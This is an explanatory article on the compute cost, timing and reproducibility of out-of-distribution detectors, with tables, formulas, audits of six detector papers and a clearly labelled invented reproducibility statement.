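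Training time can determine which detectors appear in a comparison. *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector* (Liu and Qin, 2023) leaves the detector CSI out of its ImageNet results because, according to Sun and colleagues, training it takes three months on eight RTX 2080 Ti GPUs. That is about 17,000 GPU-hours, or around $8,600 at an assumed price of $0.50 per GPU-hour, to train one network from one seed.

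### Counting the work a detector adds

Readers can roughly estimate a detector's compute requirements from its formula, without timing it. The maximum softmax probability, for example, needs one forward pass through the network and then one exponential per class.

ODIN, an older detector, needs about three times as much computation as a single forward pass. It runs the image through the network and computes the gradient, which is how the largest softmax probability would change with each pixel. It then shifts every pixel slightly and runs the new image through the network again. Computing the gradient takes at least about as much work as a forward pass, because it means going back through every layer.

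The nearest-neighbour detector needs only one forward pass, but it compares the features with every stored training vector. With $N$ vectors of $P$ numbers each, this takes about $NP$ multiplications, plus some sorting. The plain Mahalanobis detector takes about $CP^2$ multiplications for $C$ classes.

Liu and Qin designed their own detector, fDBD, to add almost nothing. It measures how far an image's features would have to move before the network changed its prediction from the current class $\hat c$ to another class $c$:

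$$\tilde D(x, c) = \frac{\lvert \ell_{\hat c}(x) - \ell_c(x)\rvert}{\lVert w_{\hat c} - w_c\rVert_2}$$

The network has already computed the logits in the numerator, and the denominators are the same for every image, so the program can calculate them in advance. The score is the average of these distances over the other classes, divided by the distance from the features to the mean of the training features. Computing the score takes on the order of $C + P$ operations.

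| Detector | Formula | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| fDBD | $C + P$ | about 500 | about 3,000 |
| Mahalanobis | $CP^2$ | 2.6 million | 4.2 billion |
| Nearest neighbour | $NP$ | 25.6 million | 2.6 billion |

For comparison, a forward pass takes roughly 560 million multiplications on the CIFAR version of ResNet-18 and 4 billion on ResNet-50. By this count, the nearest-neighbour search should add about 5% to the running time on CIFAR-10. Liu and Qin's measurements on a Tesla T4 GPU are very different from this estimate. The table gives the time per image in milliseconds for two CIFAR-10 classifiers, with the increase over the time for maximum softmax probability in brackets.

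| Detector | ResNet-18 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| fDBD | 0.53 (0%) | 0.88 (1%) |
| ViM | 0.70 (32%) | 0.95 (9%) |
| ODIN | 1.34 (153%) | 3.04 (249%) |
| Nearest neighbour | 1.95 (268%) | 1.86 (114%) |
| Mahalanobis, full version | 2.83 (434%) | 7.55 (768%) |

ODIN takes 2.5 and 3.5 times as long as the softmax detector, about what the number of passes predicts. The nearest-neighbour detector adds 268% on ResNet-18, compared with the 5% predicted by counting multiplications. That count doesn't include the time needed to read about 100 MB of stored features, or reflect that the search may run on the CPU, depending on the software. Operation counts can also mislead when comparing networks. Batzner and colleagues found that S–T performs over 20 times as many operations as AST, another method they tested, but takes only about 40% longer because its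 operations are easier to run in parallel.

The code can also do far more work than necessary. The Mahalanobis count of 4.2 billion assumes a separate matrix multiplication for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. But all the classes share one covariance matrix, so the program can factor its inverse as $\hat\Sigma^{-1} = LL^\top$ and use

$$\bigl(f(x)-\hat\mu_c\bigr)^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1} \bigl(f(x)-\hat\mu_c\bigr) = \bigl\lVert L^\top f(x) - L^\top \hat\mu_c \bigr\rVert_2^2$$

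A program can compute $L^\top\hat\mu_c$ once for each class in advance. Each image then needs one multiplication by $L^\top$ and 1,000 ordinary distances, or about 6 million multiplications in total. This takes almost 700 times less computation and gives the same scores apart from rounding. A published time for "the Mahalanobis detector" therefore applies only to the program that was timed. *TriScore* makes this point about its own table, in which GEN is slower than TriScore even though GEN needs only one forward pass. The paper attributes this to the code that processes each batch after the pass.

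### Overhead ratios

The overhead ratio expresses the time a detector adds as a share of the network's own time. If the network takes 5 ms and the network and detector together take 6 ms, the overhead is

$$\frac{6 - 5}{5} = 20\%$$

Suppose a network takes 5 ms to run and adding a detector raises the total to 6 ms, an overhead of 20%. On a machine that is twice as fast at everything, the times are 2.5 and 3 ms and the overhead is still 20%. Ratios therefore tend to carry over to other machines better than absolute times do. But if a new GPU halves only the network's time and the detector still spends 1 ms searching on the CPU, the total is 3.5 ms and the overhead is 40%.

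Batzner and colleagues timed their methods on five GPUs, which gives an idea of how stable such ratios are. Their detector, EfficientAD, trains a small student network to imitate a teacher network on normal images and flags images on which the two disagree. It also uses an autoencoder to find problems such as a missing part. EfficientAD-S is the smaller of its two versions. The table shows latency in milliseconds for a single image.

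| GPU | EfficientAD-S | FastFlow | DSR | AST | S–T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | 2.2 | 16.5 | 17.2 | 53.1 | 74.7 |
| RTX A5000 | 2.5 | 17.1 | 18.0 | 53.4 | 81.0 |
| Tesla V100 | 3.9 | 26.1 | 24.8 | 75.6 | 82.2 |
| RTX 3080 | 3.8 | 27.5 | 24.6 | 82.3 | 99.6 |
| RTX 2080 Ti | 4.5 | 31.0 | 34.5 | 87.1 | 121.7 |

EfficientAD-S takes twice as long on the slowest of the five GPUs as on the fastest, but FastFlow's latency stays between 6.7 and 7.5 times that of EfficientAD-S. Other ratios vary more. S–T takes 52% longer than AST on the A5000 but only 9% longer on the V100, and FastFlow and DSR swap ranks in speed on two of the GPUs. Batzner and colleagues say that EfficientAD-S cuts AST's latency by a factor of 24. That figure comes from the A6000, the most favourable of the five GPUs. EfficientAD-S is still much faster than AST on the V100, where the factor is 19.

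EfficientAD documents its timing procedure unusually well, includes pseudocode, and links to the code of several competing methods. It doesn't link to its own code, so a second team has to write a reimplementation or use someone else's. If that reimplementation takes 5 ms on an A6000, the team can't easily tell whether the published latency is wrong or the reimplementation is slow.

Running-time ratios also depend on the batch size, even on the same GPU. *Gradient Short-Circuit* (2025) reports running times on an RTX 3090 relative to the maximum softmax probability. With small batches, ODIN and the exact version of the paper's own detector could take more than three times as long. With batches of 16, the exact version took 2.02 times as long, and an approximate version that skips the second forward pass took 1.37 times as long.

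Both times in a ratio also need to come from the same machine. Liu and Qin's ImageNet table lists 7.04 ms for the maximum softmax probability and 6.81 ms for fDBD, which would give fDBD a negative overhead. According to a footnote, all the results except those for fDBD and ViM come from Sun and colleagues. If this includes the latencies, the 0.23 ms gap probably reflects different machines or procedures. The same table lists 7.05 ms for ODIN, which is far too short for two forward passes and a gradient when one pass takes 7.04 ms, so the timed version may have left out the pixel shift.

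A ratio can also look small because the denominator is large. *When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026) reports that its detector of false answers adds 0.0126 seconds per question to about 0.64 seconds of text generation, or 2%, on an A100 with batches of 256. The percentage would be higher if the model generated text faster. The language model in *AP-OOD* (2026) has an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. The encoder accounts for about 10% of the running time, so a detector that adds 20% to the encoder's time adds 2% to the total. The system can also skip writing outputs for the inputs it flags. If it flags 5% of them, this saves about 4.5% of the total time, which is more than the detector adds.

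### When a limit on time or memory changes the scores

Slower hardware delays results, and it can also change them if the experiment has a time or memory limit.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measured this effect with a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs to complete a task. It did not test anomaly detectors. The benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic ran the same Claude model on the same tasks under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with strict enforcement.

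The increase had two causes. Under strict enforcement, 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, often when a brief spike in memory use made the system shut the task down. Allowing three times the recommended resources cut this to 2.1%, but the success rate hardly changed, because the agent would have failed most of those tasks anyway. Above that limit, success rose by almost 4 percentage points while errors fell by only 1.6. The agent could now use memory-intensive approaches, such as installing large software packages, so the looser limit made the test easier. On SWE-bench, another coding benchmark, five times the memory raised the success rate by only 1.54 points.

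Most detector experiments are less exposed to this problem because the network scores a fixed set of inputs, but memory limits can still affect them. The stored ImageNet features for the nearest-neighbour detector take up about 10.5 GB, which won't fit on an 8 GB GPU. One solution is to keep a random 1% of them. When Sun and colleagues did this and reduced $k$ from 1,000 to 10 to match, the average AUROC fell from 85.01% to 84.59%. The loss is small, but two teams that both report "nearest neighbour on ImageNet" could differ by this much only because one had a smaller GPU.

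Time limits can do more damage. Suppose a monitoring system lets an input through as normal if the detector hasn't answered in time, which amounts to giving it the lowest possible score. If a share $q$ of both normal and anomalous inputs run out of time at random, an AUROC of $A$ becomes

$$A' = (1-q)^2 A + q(1-q) + \tfrac12 q^2$$

The first term covers pairs in which both inputs finish, the second covers pairs in which only the anomalous input finishes, and the third covers ties between two unfinished inputs. Pairs in which only the normal input finishes are ranked in the wrong order and add nothing. With $A = 0.95$ and $q = 0.1$, the AUROC falls to 0.86. A faster GPU would bring it back to 0.95 with the same code and weights.

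A detector takes about the same time to process each image of a fixed size, so a time limit tends to affect either nearly all of them or none. Prompts to a language model vary in length, and the longest are the most likely to exceed the limit. If anomalous prompts are usually longer, the detector will miss more of them on a slow machine. A paper that sets a time limit should report its value, how many normal and anomalous inputs reached it, and what score those inputs received.

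## What detector papers actually report

Detector papers differ widely in how much they provide for other researchers to work with. The six works below cover images, language models, graphs and a simulated spacecraft. They illustrate practice between 2017 and 2026, but the set is too small and too deliberately varied to show how common any practice is.

- Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, introduced the ODIN detector.
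- EleutherAI, a research organisation, described in a blog post its early work on the "quirky" language models that Johnston and colleagues later wrote up as a paper.
- Novello, Prudent and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods*, merged the scores of several detectors into one.
- Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, tested detectors on a program that lands a simulated spacecraft.
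- Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured how much a detector gains from tuning on the same anomalous dataset that later tests it.
- Lu and Yan (2026), in *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?*, audited the code of detectors for unusual graphs, such as molecules.

| Work | Code | Weights | Accuracy | Seeds and repeats | Hardware and software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
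| Liang and colleagues | Promised, with a link | Training recipe given | 95.19% and 96.29% on CIFAR-10 | Single values, no error bars | PyTorch |
| EleutherAI | Linked, with a warning | Public base models, then fine-tuned | Lists failed fine-tuning runs | Dataset seed 0 | Models with 7 to 8 billion weights |
| Novello and colleagues | Public | Public OpenOOD networks | Not stated | Data split seed 42, no error bars | RTX 4090 or RTX 3080 |
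| Mittag and colleagues | Public, version recorded for each run | Released | Mean return of about 230 | One policy, 20 episodes per anomaly | Apple GPU backend, three software versions |
| Lee and Kang | No link in the main text | 11 public networks, 18 newly trained | Listed for each training run | Three seeds on CIFAR-100 | RTX 4090, PyTorch, timm |
| Lu and Yan | Released, benchmark fixed at one commit | Outputs of each run released | Not applicable | Five data folds, extra seeds | AMD EPYC CPUs, A100 GPUs |

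None of the six papers bases its main claim on speed or memory use, so hardware details matter mainly for estimating the computing resources a rerun would need.

### ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector

ODIN has two settings, a temperature $T$ that divides the logits before the softmax and a step size $\varepsilon$ that controls how far each pixel moves:

$$S(x;T) = \max_c \frac{e^{\ell_c(x)/T}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\ell_{c'}(x)/T}}, \qquad \tilde x = x - \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\bigl(-\nabla_x \log S(x;T)\bigr)$$

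ODIN flags an image if $S(\tilde x;T)$ is at or below a threshold. Liang and colleagues tested it on a DenseNet that mislabelled 4.81% of the CIFAR-10 test images and a Wide ResNet that mislabelled 3.71%. With the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, ODIN also accepted 4.3% of cropped Tiny ImageNet images on the DenseNet and 23.4% on the Wide ResNet, even though the Wide ResNet was the better classifier.

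ODIN's tuning is harder to reproduce than its formula. For each anomalous dataset, Liang and colleagues set aside 1,000 images and tried all 210 combinations of ten temperatures and 21 step sizes. Their main results cover seven anomalous datasets on four trained networks, so "ODIN" can refer to up to 28 different pairs of temperature and step size. They list all their settings in an appendix and argue that the choice of tuning images hardly matters. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) proposes a way to choose the step size without any anomalies.

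The paper also promises code "to reproduce all experimental results" and links to a repository, though readers have to follow the link to see what it holds now. The code would be useful even for small questions, such as why the abstract says the DenseNet's error rate fell from 34.7% to 4.3% while the experiments section says it fell from 34% to 4.2%. The text doesn't explain the difference.

In the main comparison of the original experiments, ODIN had a higher AUROC than the maximum softmax probability in all 28 cases. Novello and colleagues later reran both detectors on newer networks and averaged the results separately for near and far anomalies on each of three normal datasets. ODIN was ahead in only two of these six averages. On near anomalies for CIFAR-10, it scored 71.47% and the maximum softmax probability scored 88.26%.

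The rerun contradicts any general claim that ODIN improves on the simpler detector, but it doesn't show that the 2017 results were wrong, because it used different networks and anomalies, and possibly different tuning. Novello and colleagues don't report the temperature or step size they used, so a reader would have to look for them in the code.

The full version of the Mahalanobis detector, published by Lee and colleagues in 2018, uses trained weights to combine the scores from several layers. Lee and Kang point out that it has a separate set of these weights for each anomalous dataset. A team reproducing the results therefore needs the right set of weights as well as the network.

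Novello and colleagues list a "Mahalanobis" AUROC of 91.12% for far anomalies on CIFAR-10 and 59.96% for near anomalies on CIFAR-100. They don't say which layers they used or whether they shifted the inputs, so these figures can't be used to check the original results.

### EleutherAI's branch of cupbearer

The code for EleutherAI's detectors is in a branch of *cupbearer*, a Python library for mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks for unusual processing inside a network. The library defines a common interface for tasks and detectors, so researchers can try new detectors on existing tasks. EleutherAI warned that the code "may presently be difficult to use".

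Code that can change is a more serious problem than awkward code, which a determined team can work through. *Cupbearer*'s developers describe the library as under heavy development and recommend installing it directly from GitHub because the packaged version is often out of date. Their command fetches the newest version, so two teams that follow the same instructions a month apart may run different programs. A commit identifier solves this because it refers to one fixed state of the code, whereas a branch name points to something new after every change.

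The blog post is fairly specific about the models. EleutherAI fine-tuned Mistral 7B v0.1 on 12 datasets using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The post lists the maximum number of passes through each dataset, from 15 to 120, and the exact options and seed for generating the prompts. But for SciQ, a science dataset, the team used an alternate version with additional examples supplied by another researcher, so anyone who trains on the standard version will get a different model.

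The results also depend on which datasets the team excluded because fine-tuning had failed. The blog post lists "authors" and "capitals", but Johnston and colleagues list "authors" and "modular addition" for Mistral. Yet both publications report the same average AUROC for the best detector on Mistral, 0.936, and the same two secondary averages, 0.926 and 0.964. Averages over different datasets would match this closely only by coincidence, so one of the lists is probably wrong.

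The paper's account of Llama is also inconsistent. The methods section lists the failures as SciQ, "hemisphere" and "authors", while the results section lists SciQ, "hemisphere" and a dataset on natural language inference. An error like this can matter, because replacing a dataset with an AUROC of 0.6 by one with an AUROC of 1 raises a ten-dataset average by 0.04. A list of the model and dataset pairs behind each average would resolve the inconsistency.

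### Combined detectors on public networks

Novello and colleagues downloaded trained classifiers from OpenOOD instead of training their own. They used their own library, Oodeel, to compute 28 detection scores for each image, then searched for combinations that worked better than any single score. Their results are unusually easy to check because the networks are public and Zhang and colleagues had already tested some of the same detectors on them.

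OpenOOD offers three networks for each of these datasets, and Novello and colleagues don't specify which they used. Some arithmetic gets around this. Among three values, none can lie more than $\sqrt{2}$ standard deviations from their mean. For near anomalies on CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues reported a Mahalanobis AUROC of 58.69 ± 0.09, so each of their three networks must have scored within

$$\sqrt{2} \times 0.09 \approx 0.13 \text{ points}$$

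of 58.69%. Novello and colleagues got 59.96%, which is 1.27 points higher. Their nearest-neighbour result, 79.73%, is 0.45 points below Zhang and colleagues' mean, when the largest possible gap is about 0.21. If both teams used the same files, the difference must come from the detector code, its settings or the test images. On CIFAR-10 the two teams agree to within 0.2 points for both detectors.

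It is also unclear which network was used for ImageNet-200. Novello and colleagues call it a ResNet-50 from OpenOOD, but Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18s for that benchmark. Either the name is wrong or the file came from somewhere else, and a hash of the file would show which.

Novello and colleagues write that hardware and software differences may cause minor fluctuations but that these are "negligible" for their main claims. This is very likely true of hardware differences for image classifiers like these. The claim is less convincing for software, because a gap of 1.27 points is larger than many of the improvements they report, which range from nothing to 4.5 points for the better combinations. However, they computed the single and combined scores with the same library, so an oddity in that library would affect both.

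### What the NeurIPS checklist asks

Novello and colleagues appended the checklist that the NeurIPS conference uses, in its 2024 wording. Authors answer each question with "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and add a short justification. Several questions concern reproducibility:

- Does the paper disclose everything needed to reproduce the main results, as far as it affects the main claims?
- Does it provide open access to data and code, with enough instructions to run them?
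- Does it specify the data splits, the hyperparameters and how the authors chose them?
- Does it report error bars or similar information, and explain what variation they capture?
- Does it describe the computing resources for each experiment?

The conference encourages authors to release code but doesn't require it. Under the guidelines, reviewers can't reject a paper just for lacking code unless the code is central to the contribution, as with a new open-source benchmark. Authors who don't release code must still provide a reasonable way to reproduce the result. For a new model, this can be access to the model or instructions for building it. Training instructions can therefore satisfy the checklist, even though reproducing a post-hoc detector's results requires the exact weights.

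Under the guidelines for the question on computing resources, authors should report the type of processor, the memory, the compute for each run and in total, and whether the project used more compute than the paper reports, for example on failed experiments. Novello and colleagues answer "yes" to this question. They name two GPU models, add that a laptop can handle everything after the scoring, and estimate that testing all 378 pairs of detectors takes a few hours on a modern CPU. Their "yes" is generous, because they don't give the GPU hours or memory for computing the scores.

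The paper answers "no" on whether it reports error bars, and gives two reasons. The original benchmark scores came without information about statistical significance, and the only randomness comes from the data splits, which were fixed with seed 42. The first reason is hard to accept, because Zhang and colleagues had published standard deviations for the same three benchmarks. The second could have been addressed without a GPU, because its authors had already stored all the scores and could have repeated the analysis on several splits.

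### A benchmark that records every run

The code rule for benchmarks would apply to *OOD-RL-Bench*, and Mittag and colleagues release their code. The benchmark covers reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act by trial and error. A trained network, called a policy, fires the engines of a simulated lunar lander, and the detectors look for faults such as noisy sensors or a stuck engine.

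Mittag and colleagues provide the most complete record of the six works. They publish the policy's weights and report that it earns an average of about 230 points over 30 landings, a measure comparable to a classifier's accuracy. They name Python 3.13.9, PyTorch 2.9.1, NumPy 2.4.0 and MPS, PyTorch's backend for Apple GPUs. Each run also writes a file, `run_meta.yaml`, with the versions of the benchmark and its dependencies, the device, the running time and the full configuration. Every number in the results tables corresponds to an entry in a released file.

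The released files are especially useful here because the same scores can give very different AUROCs. In each episode, the fault begins a third of the way through. The usual AUROC compares scores after that point with scores before it, but some detectors' scores rise during a landing even if nothing goes wrong. A detector based on how quickly similar trajectories drift apart got an AUROC of 0.901 this way, but it also got 0.812 on landings without a fault. Mittag and colleagues therefore compared each faulty landing with a clean one at the same time steps, and the detector's AUROC fell to 0.539, barely better than guessing.

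Detection delay is measured in simulation steps instead of seconds, so a slower computer doesn't lengthen it. Hardware could still affect the scores. The policy chooses one of four actions at each step, and a rounding difference between machines could change a close choice and send the lander along another path. Releasing the recorded trajectories would let others score identical data.

The main limitation, which Mittag and colleagues acknowledge, is that all the results come from one policy in one environment. Their confidence intervals, calculated from 20 episodes per fault, cover only variation between episodes. A newly trained policy might reverse the order of their two best detectors, which averaged 0.874 and 0.839.

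### Eleven public checkpoints and a warning about tuning

Lee and Kang used 11 public networks for their ImageNet experiments and list each by architecture and library, including both versions of torchvision's ResNet-50. For three networks from the timm library, they write that the files match those in an earlier paper on the Mahalanobis++ detector, so a reader has to consult that paper too. For CIFAR-100, they trained six architectures with three seeds each, using one recipe, and they give the accuracy of every run in an appendix.

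They also list three ways in which their CIFAR test data differ from OpenOOD's. For example, they used all 10,000 Tiny ImageNet validation images, including those that OpenOOD removes. They even specify how they average. CIFAR-100 has two near and four far anomalous datasets. If $N$ and $F$ are the average AUROCs on the near and far sets, weighting all six datasets equally instead of weighting the two groups equally changes the overall result by

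$$\frac{2N + 4F}{6} - \frac{N + F}{2} = \frac{F - N}{6}$$

When near and far results differ by 9 points, the two averages differ by 1.5 points. Lee and Kang report that the choice of average changes some of their CIFAR-100 results by more than a point.

The paper's paragraph on hardware and software lists the GPU, PyTorch and timm but gives no version numbers. It also reports that distances and covariances were computed in 64 bits from features stored in 16 bits. Storing features in 16 bits can change each one by up to about 0.05%, so a team that keeps them in 32 bits should expect slightly different scores.

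Lee and Kang's experiment shows why papers need to name their tuning data. They fitted detectors on half of an anomalous dataset and tested them on the other half. They also fitted detectors on the other anomalous datasets and tested them on those same held-out images. They call the difference in AUROC the inflation.

| What they fitted | ImageNet: inflation | CIFAR-100: inflation |
|---|---|---|
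| One constant, chosen on a separate validation dataset | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| One constant, chosen on the test dataset | 0.52 | 1.53 |
| Weights for 13 summary scores | 1.94 | 4.80 |
| Weights for all features | 7.26 | 19.82 |

A detector with many fitted weights can learn to recognise a particular dataset instead of anomalies in general. On CIFAR-100, the detector with weights for all features reached 94.51% when it was fitted on data from the test dataset, but only 74.70% when it wasn't. The lower result is worse than the 80.84% reached by a score with no fitted parameters.

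ODIN has only two settings, so if it behaves like the detectors with one constant, tuning can't explain most of its original gains, which reached 20 points. Tuning could explain more of the gains from Novello and colleagues' combined detectors, because they chose the combinations on one half of each anomalous dataset and tested them on the other. When they shortlisted combinations using substitute anomalies instead, the best combination's lead on ImageNet-200's far anomalies shrank from 2.8 points to 1.0.

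### An audit that found what the papers left out

Lu and Yan read the code behind UB-GOLD, a benchmark of 12 detectors for whole graphs, and compared it with the published description. The benchmark's developers had disclosed that they tuned hyperparameters on the test labels and had called their results upper bounds. But their code also saved the checkpoint with the highest test AUROC from each training run, a step their paper doesn't describe.

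Lu and Yan measured the effect of checkpoint selection by comparing the chosen checkpoint with the last one from the same run. Over the 12 detectors and nine datasets, selection raised the mean AUROC by 5.12 points (95% confidence interval 3.97 to 6.24). About half of the gain was linked to choosing the checkpoint and reporting results on the same graphs. The same two detectors ranked highest under every selection rule, so that part of the comparison holds, although the scores were too high. The order of the other detectors depended on the rule, the hyperparameters and the seed. Eight of 14 other code bases used test labels to choose checkpoints or hyperparameters.

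A released checkpoint can reproduce a published score exactly and still give a misleading picture of the detector, so the paper also has to explain how its authors chose the checkpoint.

Lu and Yan made two other findings that would be almost impossible to make from a paper's text alone. For two sets of molecules, UB-GOLD's loading code treated the first label in each training file as 0 and trained on the graphs labelled 1. The files happened to start with an inactive molecule, so the detectors learned active molecules as normal, while the test counted active molecules as anomalies. Lu and Yan left out both sets. They also found that the test evaluations during training use the same random number generator as the training. A team that deletes those evaluations may get different weights from the same seed.

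Lu and Yan ran their experiments on a fixed commit of UB-GOLD, c940457, using AMD EPYC processors and 40 GB A100 GPUs. They release the data splits, their evaluation code and the outputs of each run, so others can check the comparisons without retraining 21 detectors. They also acknowledge that they couldn't verify the published results of every recent method in their own reruns.

### A model reproducibility statement

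The statement below is for an imaginary detector called GapScore. All its names, files and values are invented.

> **Reproducibility statement for GapScore (invented example)**
>
> GapScore divides the distance from an image's features to the $k$-th nearest training image by the distance from that training image to its own $k$-th nearest neighbour. We claim that it detects SVHN house numbers better than the nearest-neighbour detector on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with our recipe. We haven't tested other architectures, normal datasets or anomalies. The code is in the public repository `gapscore`, release 1.0.2, commit 7c41e9b. Running `reproduce.sh` downloads the networks and regenerates every number in the paper, and `train.sh` trains the networks again. `requirements.lock` pins all packages, including Python 3.12.8 and PyTorch 2.9.1 with CUDA 12.8. We trained five networks with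 seeds 1 to 5 and released the final checkpoint of each, after 200 passes through the training data. The SHA-256 hash of the first file begins with 3fa9c04e, and `hashes.txt` contains all five hashes in full. The networks label 9,498, 9,511, 9,487, 9,503 and 9,506 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly. For each network, `check.npz` contains the features and logits of ten test images, so that users can check their set-up. We chose $k = 20$ for GapScore and $k = 50$ for the nearest-neighbour detector from the same five candidates: 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. We made these choices on a sixth network, trained with seed 0, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images as normal data and 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images as anomalies, and excluded that network and those images from the results. We tested on the other 9,000 CIFAR-10 test images and all 26,032 SVHN test images. The release lists every file name with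 its label and its score from each detector and network. On seeds 1 to 5, GapScore's AUROCs are 94.1%, 95.0%, 93.2%, 94.6% and 93.6%, and the nearest-neighbour detector's are 93.0%, 93.8%, 92.9%, 93.4% and 93.1%. GapScore's mean lead is 0.86 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.33 to 1.39, calculated from the five paired differences. Wherever we report FPR95, it is the share of anomalies that pass when the threshold accepts 95% of normal images. We computed all scores in 32-bit arithmetic with TF32 switched off, on an RTX 4090 with 24 GB of memory. When we repeated the scoring on an A100, no score changed by more than 0.000004, and every AUROC stayed the same to two decimal places. With our released networks, others should match our AUROCs to within 0.01 points. For one new network trained with our recipe, we expect an AUROC between 91.9% and 96.3%. On the RTX 4090, the network takes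 2.0 ms per image alone and 2.5 ms with GapScore, an overhead of 25%. These are medians of 1,000 passes with one image at a time, after 1,000 warm-up passes, measured from the start of the transfer to the GPU until the score reaches the CPU. The 99th percentile with GapScore is 2.9 ms. Peak GPU memory is 1.1 GB, including the stored training features. Training took 1.5 GPU hours per network, or 9 hours for all six. Scoring took 1 hour, and earlier experiments that don't appear in the paper took 25 hours, for a total of 35 GPU hours.
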